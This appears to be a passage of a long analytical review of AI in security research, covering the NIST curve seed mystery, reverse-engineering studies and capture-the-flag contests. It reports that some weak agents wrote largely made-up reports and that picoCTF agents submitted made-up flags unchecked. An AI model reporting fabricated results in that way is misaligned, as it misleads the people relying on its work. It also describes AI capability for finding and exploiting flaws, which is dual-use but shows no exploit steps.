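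Models have since taken on much of what he did by hand. Big Sleep reviews changes to Chrome's JavaScript engine every day, and in the search of OpenBSD, Claude Mythos Preview rated the files itself while another copy checked the reports. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, this model could find and exploit flaws autonomously in almost every piece of software the company's researchers tried. People are still involved. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign*, a 2026 report of a flaw in a cryptographic library, credits Claude with the discovery and the company's security team with the triage, which means sorting real and serious reports from the rest.

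Claude Mythos Preview also helped researchers find better attacks that target the mathematics of encryption rather than mistakes in programs. One was against HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another against a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affects systems in use. This section's second case, about a suspected weakness in a cryptographic standard, belongs to the same line of work.

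### Unexplained numbers from the NSA

Digital signatures let a computer check that a website or a piece of software is what it appears to be. NIST adopted a popular kind, ECDSA, in 2000, together with a set of recommended elliptic curves. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, the best known of these have the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*),

where "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number *p*. For nearly every value of *b*, breaking the encryption is impractical as far as anyone knows. But someone might secretly know of rare values that make it easy.

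The standard derived *b* by putting a published number, called a seed, through a hash function, to show that nobody had picked *b* by hand. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can aim for a particular output. But whoever chose the seed could still have tried a great many and kept one that gave a weak curve. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and didn't explain them. It also put a backdoor, a deliberate hidden weakness, into a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

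Practitioners mostly trusted the curves anyway. Their main argument, made by the mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes, was that the NSA would have needed to know of a class of weak curves so large that outsiders would surely have found it by now.

### The joke about a pay rise

In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician behind the seeds, where they came from. According to Cook, Solinas replied that he had hashed a humorous English sentence but couldn't remember the sentence or the exact procedure. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes one version of the recollection, in which the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" or "Bob and Jerry rule". In that version, a colleague, Bob Reiter, wrote the code and had also forgotten the details.

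This memory came from the person best placed to know. Searchers used it as they would a hunch, to decide where to look before anyone had proof.

Solinas himself tried every similar phrase he could think of, without success, and died in early 2023. Steve Weis, who researched the history of the seeds, asked NIST for its records, and NIST replied in 2019 that it had no relevant documents (MuckRock, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*). The notes to a podcast episode with Weis (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2023) describe "the point where we find an intelligible English string" as still to come.

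That October, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward of $12,288, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he presented the problem as a challenge for people who crack passwords. The sentence probably mentioned Solinas and included a counter, since most hashes don't yield a usable curve and the NSA would have needed to try many. The counter might be decimal or binary, and the sentence might end with a full stop. Valsorda later added other possibilities, such as hashing the sentence repeatedly, and supplied a list of about 12,000 hashes to cover one of them.

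Valsorda warned that the recollections might be wrong in some details, and he promised to pay however the winner found the answer. But the hint shaped the search. *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, cited the "major hint" in his announcement to recruit more people to look for the phrase. Owen (2026) reports in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that Anthropic employees had also tried to guess the phrase and found nothing either.

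The searches had ruled out very little, because each failure eliminated only certain sentences in certain formats and left countless others. They might have continued indefinitely without anyone learning that the theory was false.

### What the model tried instead

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the passphrase theory. Nobody told the model to start with that theory, though the theory may well have been in its training data, because people had been discussing it publicly for years.

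Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and wrote a tool to check the seeds for traces of one. According to Owen, Claude noticed that when some of the seeds are divided into five blocks of 32 binary digits, every block begins with a zero. Anthropic put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 5,810. A generator called lrand48, which comes with libraries for the C programming language, produces this pattern because its outputs are only 31 binary digits long.

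The pattern was visible in Valsorda's 2023 announcement, which lists the seeds in hexadecimal. A block that begins with a zero bit has a first hexadecimal character between 0 and 7, and this is true of every block in four of the listed seeds. Those four belong to a little-used family of curves that the reward didn't cover. More importantly, the false recollection that the seeds were hashes led people to search in the wrong place and gave them no reason to look for patterns in the seeds, since the output of a good hash function has none.

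The generator works by simple arithmetic. It stores a number *x* of 48 binary digits, and at each step replaces it with

*ax* + *c* (mod 2⁴⁸),

where *a* and *c* are fixed constants. The program that uses the generator sees only part of each new number. For the main curves it had kept even less than usual, so Claude used lattice reduction, a standard technique that can recover a hidden number from many partial views of it. The arithmetic can also be run backwards, and doing so revealed the number that had started each sequence. In every case this was the time on the computer's clock, in seconds since 1970. The times for the five main NIST curves and five related ones fell between May 1997 and April 1998.

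The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a seed has 160 bits and a generator with 48 bits of internal state can produce at most one in 2¹¹² of the possible seeds. Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that he reimplemented the procedure and obtained the published values. The winning team gave the tripled reward to charity. Its members included Weis, whose earlier research had helped inspire the hunt for a phrase.

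### How much the answer settles

The finding makes a backdoor much less likely. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a method for targeting a hypothetical class of weak curves, but the method would have required about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, or roughly 10²¹ options. Valsorda calculates that someone who could pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, would have had barely 30 bits, or about a billion options. He considers the method completely ruled out.

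The NSA's program rejected about half of the seeds that would have worked. Neither Valsorda nor Anthropic knows why, though Valsorda suggests a bug may be the cause. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the program passed over the 876th candidate and settled on the 1,842nd. In 2023 Valsorda had estimated a 99% chance that the counter for this curve would be below 1,175, so searchers who relied on this reasonable estimate would have stopped too early. Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, notes that the origins of one other seed and of the fixed starting points used with four of the main curves are still unknown, and that the result is not a mathematical proof that nobody sought a hidden property.

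### When a hunch is worth giving to a model

Comparing half an hour of machine time with 25 years of human failure is misleading, because few people worked on the seeds seriously and most of those who did were looking for a sentence. No group of cryptographers received the problem without the recollection, so nobody knows how long people would have taken under the same conditions.

Cook thinks the solution combined a lot of brute force with some cleverness in deciding what to test, and he calls even the cleverness a sort of brute force "at a higher level of abstraction". If so, the task suited a language model well, because wrong guesses took little effort to rule out. A computer can check whether a proposed generator reproduces all 160 digits. Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so anyone who had thought of trying every possible clock time could have done it.

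Heelan's wrong guesses took a lot of his time because he had to read them. A hunch is more useful when only an expert can check the results. If it removes most of the false leads, it can save days of work, which may be worth the risk that it also removes something real. When a machine can easily check the results, a hunch saves less work, and a confident one may do more harm than good.

A person's contribution to a joint search is the combined result minus what the AI achieves alone, so it can be negative. If the employee had told Claude about the joke phrase, the model might have spent its half hour testing sentences, or it might have dismissed the idea within a minute. Running the same model on the same question with and without the recollection would settle this at very little cost.

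Heelan's instruction to look for use-after-free flaws seems to have helped, since o3 found one he didn't know about. But the 12,000 lines of code may also have contained serious flaws of other kinds, which he hadn't asked the model to look for.

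## Reverse engineering with an AI assistant and by AI agents alone

Two studies of reverse engineering come closer to comparing work with and without AI help than Heelan or the people who hunted for the NIST seeds, who never ran the same search both ways. In the first study, people analysed two small programs, one with an AI assistant and one without. In the second, AI agents analysed the same two programs alone, and the researchers marked the agents' work by nearly the same scheme. Together the studies cover people alone, people with AI, and AI alone, although the AI in the second was much newer.

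### Two programs and a score

Most commercial software reaches outsiders only as machine code. Compiling source code into machine code removes the names and comments that explained what each part was for. A decompiler translates the machine code back into something like source code, but it gives functions meaningless labels in place of their descriptive names. Anyone looking for flaws in such a program first has to work out what many of its functions do.

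In *Decompiling the Synergy* (February 2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues measured how AI affects this work. They wrote two programs, a 427-line server that answers remote requests and a 461-line encrypted file manager. As in a CTF, each program protected a secret. Participants read the decompiled code in IDA Pro, a standard tool, and explained in writing how someone could get the secret. They could use only static analysis, which means reading the code without running it.

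Two researchers marked each explanation, giving one point for each of seven facts about the program and an eighth for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 753 of 768 decisions. The paper's "understanding rate" is a participant's score divided by the minutes spent, so 4 points in 50 minutes is a rate of 0.08.

The rate accounts for participants stopping when they liked, but it doesn't separate how fast they worked from how much of the problem they solved. Someone who earns three easy points in 20 minutes and gives up has a higher rate than someone who solves the whole problem in an hour.

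### Novices caught up with experts

The participants were 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years of experience, and 24 novices, who averaged two. Each worked on two programs, one of which was randomly assigned to be done with AI and the other without. The team recorded over 109 hours of work.

The assistant was GPT-4o unless the participant chose another model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could right-click on a function to ask the model to summarise it, identify it, rename it or its variables, look for vulnerabilities in it, or explain a standard library function. They could also type questions into a chat box.

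With the assistant, novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, an increase of about 98% before rounding. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.06 for novices without AI, but that seems to be the average of all their sessions.) Experts averaged about 0.08, and the assistant made little difference to their rate.

Novices' gain was statistically significant and experts' was not, but a direct test of whether the two gains differed would be stronger evidence. With 24 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain for experts, or a moderate gap between experts and assisted novices. Experts had room to improve, since they averaged 4.8 points out of 8. Researchers disagree more broadly about whether AI helps novices more than experts.

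### What the assistant was good for

The assistant was most useful for recognising code that appears in many other programs. Both programs contained standard algorithms, such as sorting and compression, and experts with AI got through four of these functions about 2.4 times as fast as experts without it. The models also correctly named 85% of the standard functions, compared with 66% for people. People did slightly better on the rest of the code (65% to 57%), but the difference could easily be chance.

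Summaries were the most common request, making up 625 of 1,517. Participants who read a summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to have higher understanding rates. Names and comments that the AI inserted directly showed no such benefit. With AI, the number of names, comments and similar notes rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices.

Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function helps people understand it, because they have to commit to a guess about what it does. People may also just name the functions they already understand. An experiment on writing code gives the first explanation some support. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 participants looked for small changes planted in code. They took 22% less time per change in code they had written themselves than in code they had produced with a language model.

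The ten participants who did best with AI asked it about each function 1.7 times on average, and the ten who did worst asked 3.4 times. The best also tended to ask when they first opened a function. These differences are hard to interpret, since people have little reason to ask again about a function they understood the first time.

### False leads

Participants asked the assistant to look for vulnerabilities only 34 times, and those who asked more often tended to score lower. Struggling participants may have been more likely to ask, but the assistant clearly did harm in three cases, where it suggested a memory error that didn't exist and the participant included it in their explanation. These three participants spent more than twice as long as average on the functions concerned, and Basque and colleagues said in a talk about the study that all three submitted wrong solutions.

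The paper reports mistakes of some kind in 20 of the 96 explanations, and half of those 20 came from sessions without AI. A summary from EURECOM, a French research institute involved in the study, overstates this problem by saying that AI suggestions sent people after false leads in about 20% of sessions.

The assistant helped people understand programs but not find flaws. One expert called ChatGPT a game changer for reverse engineering but "not good for finding complex vulnerabilities". Heelan's tests of o3 from the same period support the same conclusion.

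### Why experts gained so little

Experts seem to have spent the time they saved on other code, which EURECOM calls "redistribution, not acceleration". On two functions with logic specific to the program, experts with AI took more than three times as long as experts without it.

Experts made nearly as many requests to the tool as novices (728 against 789) but got less out of them. Basque and colleagues attribute this partly to the way the tool worked. It mostly dealt with one function at a time, whereas the hard part for an expert is fitting the functions together and testing a theory about the whole program.

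Checking the answers also took time. EURECOM compares the result with a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. In that trial, experienced software developers worked 19% slower when they could use AI tools from early 2025.

The study didn't test any of these explanations, because it offered only one kind of assistant. But if the main problem was that the assistant worked on one function at a time, the small gain reflects the tools of 2024 more than the experts. An agent that can read the whole program isn't limited to single functions.

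### Nine models working alone

In *Humans vs. Machines* (October 2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same programs to nine models acting as agents. Each model could operate IDA Pro through 61 tools, again without running the program, and wrote an explanation at the end. The team ran each model five times on each program and had another model, GPT-5.1, mark the results on the seven facts, leaving out the eighth point.

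For comparison, they ranked the 48 people from the first study by understanding rate on each program and took the top ten.

| | Server, points of 7 | File manager, points of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
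| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Doria and colleagues used a non-inferiority test because an ordinary statistical test may miss a real difference in a small experiment. The non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the agent is more than one point worse than the top people, and the agent passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. The team chose one point because even very good analysts sometimes miss one of the seven facts.

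GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 succeeded on both programs. This is stronger evidence than the first study provides that assisted novices match experts, because that study only found no significant difference between the two groups.

The three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the top people averaged 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager. The models' understanding rate, calculated from average scores and times, was roughly 0.6 points a minute, about eight times that of the experts in the first study.

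Some of the weak models could hardly use the tools. Seventeen runs scored zero, and in about 70% of those the model made at most two useful tool calls before writing a full, largely made-up report. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 points on the server with the tools and 6.8 when the researchers instead put all the decompiled code into the prompt. Scores for AI working alone can depend heavily on how the model receives the code.

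### People reread and agents fetch

Doria and colleagues used records of every function that people and agents opened to compare the top people with the three strongest models. They counted a move as a jump if the new function was at a different level of the program and neither called the current function nor was called by it.

| Median per session | People | Strong agents |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that were jumps, server | 7% | 82% |
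| Moves that were jumps, file manager | 31% | 74% |
| Views of a function already seen, server | 86% | 8% |
| Views of a function already seen, file manager | 77% | 6% |
| Share of functions seen, server | 93% | 96% |
| Share of functions seen, file manager | 94% | 88% |

People followed the structure of the program and kept going back to the same functions, renaming things as they learned more. The agents, which kept all the code they had read in their context, fetched functions from all over the program and rarely looked at one twice, a pattern the paper calls "greedy fetching". They never renamed anything, though they had tools for it.

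The agents adapted when the code was easier to read. When they had the original source code instead of the decompiled version, they looked at fewer functions (65% instead of 89% on the server, and 33% instead of 73% on the file manager) and understood the programs just as well.

Rereading the program tends to be a sign that an agent is stuck. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 public CTF reverse-engineering puzzles. Failed runs tended to repeat commands and analyse the whole program again, while successful ones moved on to writing code to work out the answer. On the harder puzzles, the agents recognised the central algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones. More money, more rounds or an instruction to keep going turned only 10% to 15% of failures into successes, so the agents mostly seem to have lacked understanding rather than time.

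An expert's sense of where to look helps less when an agent can read nearly all of a 450-line program in ten minutes. People have to choose what to read closely in a large program, and so do agents once the program is too big for their context window. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that the decompiled code of 2% of Linux system programs and 39% of Windows applications was too long even for models that can take in a million tokens.

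### Weaknesses in the comparison

The human group included people who had used AI. Doria and colleagues describe the top ten as unassisted, but they chose them from all 48 participants, about half of whom had used AI on any given program. The top ten on the server also took longer than the average participant (75 minutes against about 68), so they must have ranked there mainly because of high scores rather than speed.

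A bigger problem is the difference between the two generations of AI. Subtracting the agents' results from those of people with GPT-4o would give a large negative human contribution, but much of this difference would come from two years of progress in AI. Nobody ran GPT-4o alone on these programs, and the nearest substitute, Llama 3.3 from late 2024, scored 0 and 2 points. It may have failed because it couldn't handle the tools, but its scores suggest that the people in the first study did most of the reverse engineering themselves.

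GPT-5.1 is probably good enough to mark the explanations. It matched human judges on 94.5% of the 200 decisions they checked, which means about 0.4 errors per explanation. These errors would matter only if most of them favoured the agents. In Benkraouda and colleagues' study, an AI judge of comprehension agreed with a human expert 88% of the time and was usually stricter.

The marking scheme may favour agents more than the marker does. Explanations earn points for the facts they mention, and people who had just spent an hour on a program for a fixed $50 gift card may have left out things they knew, while language models usually write down everything.

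The programs may also have been in the models' training data. Doria and colleagues acknowledge that the code was public before some of the models finished training. They say the marking scheme was never public, but the first paper describes both the scheme and the solutions.

Models have memorised some public puzzles. Without seeing the files, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact answers to two of the 27 easier puzzles that Benkraouda and colleagues used. No model did this for the harder ones. When the team renamed harder puzzles that the models had solved, the models failed on 8% to 30% of them. However, each model had solved each puzzle only once, and would probably have failed some of them on a second try even with the original names.

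### Larger programs that were never public

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both program size and prior exposure. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, averaging about 16,900 lines, and software to protect them from analysis. The benchmark contains 262 versions of these programs, with six tasks for each.

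Program size mattered a great deal. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight versions of a private 1,100-line compression program within minutes. On a full-size program of the same type, GPT-5.5 solved three of eight versions and GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven. The two programs in the human studies are less than half as long as the 1,100-line program. GPT-5.5's Pro version had matched the best people, but on the whole benchmark GPT-5.5 completed all six tasks for only 3.8% of the versions.

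Newer models have largely closed this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 31.5% of the versions it could be graded on, and GPT-6 Astra completed 82.3%, at about $13.50 and 18 minutes each. Astra produced gradable results for only 181 of the 262 versions, largely because it refused others on safety grounds. In an internal test without safeguards or spending limits, it succeeded in 88% of attempts.

The models' difficulties also differed from people's. Compilers often rearrange code to make it run faster. This makes the code much harder for people to follow, but it barely affected the four strongest models. The weakest four models' scores fell by more than half when the researchers removed the names from the code.

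Even these programs may be small enough that an agent doesn't have to choose what to read. The code Heelan used had roughly eight tokens per line, and at that rate 16,900 lines come to about 140,000 tokens. Decompiled code could be several times longer and still fit in a million-token context.

### Experts with the agents of 2026

None of these studies paired an expert with a 2026 agent, so they can't show how much today's AI helps experts or how much experts add to it. Repeating the first study with new agents wouldn't tell us much, because GPT-5.5 Pro alone scores 6.8 out of 7 on the server. A new study would need programs hard enough for the agents to fail on some of them.

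Spence and colleagues' internal test suggests that an expert might help by judging which of the AI's attempts are right. GPT-6 Astra tried each of the 262 versions four times. At least one attempt succeeded on 99% of the versions, but on 69 of them other attempts failed. The benchmark's private grader could identify the right attempts, but an analyst with an unknown program would have to judge without a grader.

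An expert choosing among four attempts could raise the success rate on this benchmark by at most 11 percentage points, from 88% to 99%, by always picking a correct attempt when there was one. An expert who sometimes rejected a correct attempt would add less and could lower the rate.

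## Capture-the-flag competitions with AI assistants

In a CTF, the secret string, or flag, shows immediately whether an attempt has worked, so nobody has to judge which of an AI system's answers is right. Many teams also work on the same puzzles at the same time, which makes contests an easy way to compare people with and without AI. But players choose whether and how to use AI, and organisers often can't tell what they chose, which weakens the comparison.

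### Students with a chat assistant

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour contest on a university campus. The contest had 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points, with nine easy ones at 300 points each, six medium at 500 and two hard at 1,000. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and got a chat assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. The researchers logged 2,299 messages from 38 of them.

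Most participants were undergraduates. Seventeen had never entered a CTF, and the researchers classed only three as experts, based on how participants rated their own knowledge. The study is therefore much better evidence about how students use AI than about expert intuition.

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and most said they would want to understand a command before running it. During the contest they mostly delegated. They gave the assistant a whole challenge to solve 210 times, often with no further instructions, but worked with it to refine a solution only 51 times. After the assistant suggested a command, they typically pasted back the output within 23 seconds. They hardly ever rejected a command before trying it.

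Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that teams handed over larger tasks as the contest went on, but they report in an appendix that this was true only of lower-scoring teams and people with less experience of AI. Such a player might begin by asking which command would produce a certain output, and later ask only what to try next. Higher-scoring teams gave the assistant whole challenges early on, then broke the remaining ones into smaller pieces and did more of the thinking themselves. The researchers suggest that these teams were collecting the easy points first. If so, the teams were also finding out, with little effort, which challenges needed a person.

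### How prompts differed with expertise

Players with more AI experience used deliberate prompting techniques, such as working through a problem in steps, far more often than the others (66% against 23%). They succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for the others. These success rates exclude 221 tasks, a third of the total, because the researchers couldn't determine their outcomes from the logs.

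The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the logs and saw two ways security knowledge helped. Knowledgeable players told the model what they suspected and gave it details it couldn't access, such as error messages. One high-scoring team mentioned that a server seemed designed to delay its replies, which the model could hardly have inferred from the text of the challenge.

Players on the lowest-scoring teams often resubmitted a whole challenge in the same chat, hoping for a better answer, which Tang and colleagues compare to playing a slot machine. They report that this approach succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices in general, although their appendix defines the 13% as a failure rate. One player with no experience did much better by asking the assistant to explain things and using the answers to decide what task to give it next.

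The paper also argues that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. Among people with little CTF knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% reached a medium or high score (apparently seven people out of eleven, judging by the percentages). But the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI. Someone who has solved more than ten has also had a lot of practice at security challenges, so the measure can't separate the two skills.

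### Was the human the bottleneck?

Tang and colleagues conclude that weak prompts and missing context often held teams back more than limits in the models' reasoning did. Their main evidence is 12 AI-only entries, which combined the same three models with four agents. The agents were Claude Code (Anthropic's coding assistant), two research agents built for CTFs, and a private agent that had done well in another contest and was run by its own developers.

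| Points of 7,700 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private agent | 4,900 | 4,300 | 1,100 |
| Claude Code | 4,600 | 3,500 | 1,100 |
| NYU agent | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Cybench agent | 900 | 600 | 300 |

(Some of these totals come from adding up the challenges each agent solved. An appendix credits the NYU agent with 4,300 points, which doesn't fit its seven solves.)

The best entry would have come second among what seem to have been 43 human teams. It cost $96.32 according to the paper's introduction, or $95.32 according to a later section. The lower figure fits the cost table better. The entry reached its score in about four hours of running time. The average times per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours, so the four hours probably exclude most of the time it spent on the five challenges it failed.

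That second place slightly overstates how well the AI did, because it is the best of 12 results and each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, with more money each time. But Claude Code would have tied for third, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky entry.

It is less clear that people were the bottleneck. Agents using the same model, Sonnet 4.5, scored from 900 to 4,900 points, so the software around a model can greatly affect its results. The two best agents could install tools and type commands directly, whereas people using the chat assistant had to copy commands and output back and forth. The challenge writer said some players had become little more than an interface between the AI and the computer. Such a player slows the model down and adds nothing, but better software would fix this as well as better prompting would.

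The study also can't show how much the assistant helped anyone, because Tang and colleagues didn't assign access to it at random and nobody recorded what AI the other 54 competitors used. The "human" scoreboard therefore includes people who used AI and perhaps some who didn't.

### What a few hints added

The private agent's developers later returned to the five challenges it had failed, watching it work and stepping in when it got stuck. They solved two more, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700 and would have won the contest. By that measure, human help added 800 points, about a tenth of the total available.

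Tang and colleagues describe one of the two solves, in which the agent had first used up its budget trying to run a graphical program on a system with no display. Someone experienced in reverse engineering told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. Of these three hints, only supplying the file required no judgement about the puzzle. The developers knew which challenges the agent had failed, and they didn't give it the same extra time without hints, so some of the 800 points may reflect just another try.

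The chat logs contain weak evidence of the same effect. On a challenge about the software inside an unknown device, one team added its own knowledge to its prompts and solved the whole first part, getting further than any agent. A second team made no progress. On another challenge, the first team only pasted in the description and did no better than the agents.

The paper suggests that people still have an advantage over agents in reverse engineering, citing a solve rate 10.47 percentage points higher on those challenges. However, that number is the sum of the gaps on three challenges. The average gap is about 3.5 points, which is far too small to support the claim with so few challenges.

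### NeuroGrid's two scoreboards

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, held a much larger one called NeuroGrid in November 2025. It lasted three days and had 36 challenges, with separate competitions for human-only teams and teams using AI agents. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* analyses the 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

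The company compared the teams at each level of the rankings. The solve-rate figures below are averages of the ratios on individual challenges. The speed figures are comparisons of median solve times among the teams that solved each challenge.

| Teams compared | AI teams in the group | AI teams' solve rate, as a multiple of human-only teams' | AI teams' speed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
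| Top 25% | 30 | 2.84 | not given |
| Top 10% | 12 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 6 | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Elite teams gained the most in speed and the least in the number of challenges solved. According to Hack The Box's press release, lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Weaker teams did worse only in speed, since AI teams at the bottom of the rankings still solved more challenges than their human-only counterparts.

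The loss of speed may be partly an illusion, because a weak team with AI may eventually solve a challenge that it would otherwise have abandoned. That slow solve counts towards its average, while a human-only team's abandoned attempt has no solve time. Accounts of the overall speed also conflict, perhaps because an average gives more weight to very slow solves than a median does. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all solving teams.

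The figure of 3.2 also depends on which teams are counted. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. (The press release attributes the 16% to "top human-only teams", which seems to be a mistake.) The ratio between the two groups' solve rates can also rise while the gap shrinks. On very easy challenges, 42.6% of AI teams and 19.1% of human-only teams succeeded, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. On easy ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, which is a higher ratio but a gap of only 14.2 points.

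The gap narrows at the top partly because scores are capped. If a team solves 60% of the challenges, no rival can solve more than 1.67 times as many. The top 5% also consists of only six AI teams and 48 human-only ones. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but with eight times as many human-only teams, the best of them was likely to score higher even if the two groups were equally skilled.

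### Who was on the AI side

The report describes the AI teams as "AI-augmented" and supervised by people, but one entrant's account suggests that many were closer to AI working alone. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes the event as the first "AI-only" competition of its kind on the platform. 0ca finished fifth with 38 of the 45 flags and reports solving no challenge by hand. 0ca started the agents, noticed when they stopped and encouraged them to try something else, but worked more interactively with the AI on five challenges.

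0ca's most important decisions were about which models to use and how much to spend. To save money, 0ca started with a free model and moved to stronger ones only gradually. On the last day, a newly tried agent running GPT-5.1 solved four of the remaining challenges, two of them hard. 0ca thought that using strong models from the start would have been better. This judgement was about AI systems and required no intuition about where the vulnerabilities were.

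NeuroGrid's AI side therefore included both AI-only teams and teams of people working with AI, in unknown proportions. The difference between its result and the human-only result doesn't measure uplift, because that would require giving AI to people who would otherwise have worked without it.

Self-selection also makes the comparison harder. Teams chose which competition to enter, and those on the AI side had to connect an agent to the contest platform. People able and willing to do that probably know more and try harder than the average entrant. The human-only side was open to anyone curious enough to register. The AI teams would probably have had some of their lead even if the AI had contributed nothing. Only random assignment, as in RAND's trial of AI help in cyberattacks, can remove this problem.

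Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in another of the company's contests, held in 2026 for businesses, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, compared with 33 of the top 100. Yet agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points. The company notes that the higher share among the top 25 doesn't prove agents made teams stronger. Good teams may have adopted agents first, and players may also have used AI under their own names.

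Hack The Box sells security training, so it benefits from the finding that AI works best when skilled people use it. Its report advises companies to train staff in both security and the use of AI. The numbers may still be right, but the company chose which ones to emphasise, and its headline claim of a fourfold speed gain for elite teams is based on six AI teams.

### Six years of picoCTF

Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab runs picoCTF, a large online contest aimed at students. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, analysed the contest's logs from 2021 to 2026. The 2026 contest drew 14,286 participants.

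| | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 5,150 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71% | 81% | 100% |
| Top teams that finished everything within a day | 0% | 0% | 18% |

In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only speed separated them. The median time before somebody solved a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes. Across all teams, the success rate on hard challenges roughly tripled to more than 18%.

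The logs don't record who used AI, so Kearns and colleagues infer it by ruling out other explanations. They say the challenges were as hard as before, but they offer no independent check. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solves by weaker teams, whereas in 2026 the change appeared among the top teams within minutes of the start. AI is by far the most likely cause, particularly since some players admitted using it when they wrote in to contest their disqualification. Their agents had found made-up flags on websites and submitted them unchecked.

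The paper's evidence that players are learning less is weaker. Before AI tools were common, 84% of returning players improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. But percentile rank is relative, so a returning player can learn a great deal and still fall in the rankings if newcomers arrive with capable AI.

A capture-the-flag score from 2021 mostly reflects what people knew and how long they persisted, while a score from 2026 reflects some unknown combination of a person, a model and a budget, so the two are not comparable measures of human skill. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who competed for a top-ten international team, describes how to run an agent on every challenge for the first hour and then work on whatever is left. Debono, in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, says leaderboards increasingly measure how much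 AI computation a team can afford.

AI use by human teams also makes comparisons between humans and AI less reliable. A claim that an agent beat 90% of human teams means less each year if many of those teams were running agents too. According to the essay, bans on AI are almost impossible to enforce in open online events, so even NeuroGrid's human-only side may have included some AI users.

People have kept their advantage longest in the hardest contests. Anthropic reported that in a 2025 contest between technology companies, Claude, working alone, solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place, but solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that an AI entrant came 18th in the general division at the July 2026 final of Codegate, an international contest in Seoul. Models have improved since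 then, and neither result shows what the winning teams could have done without AI.

### What the organiser has already decided

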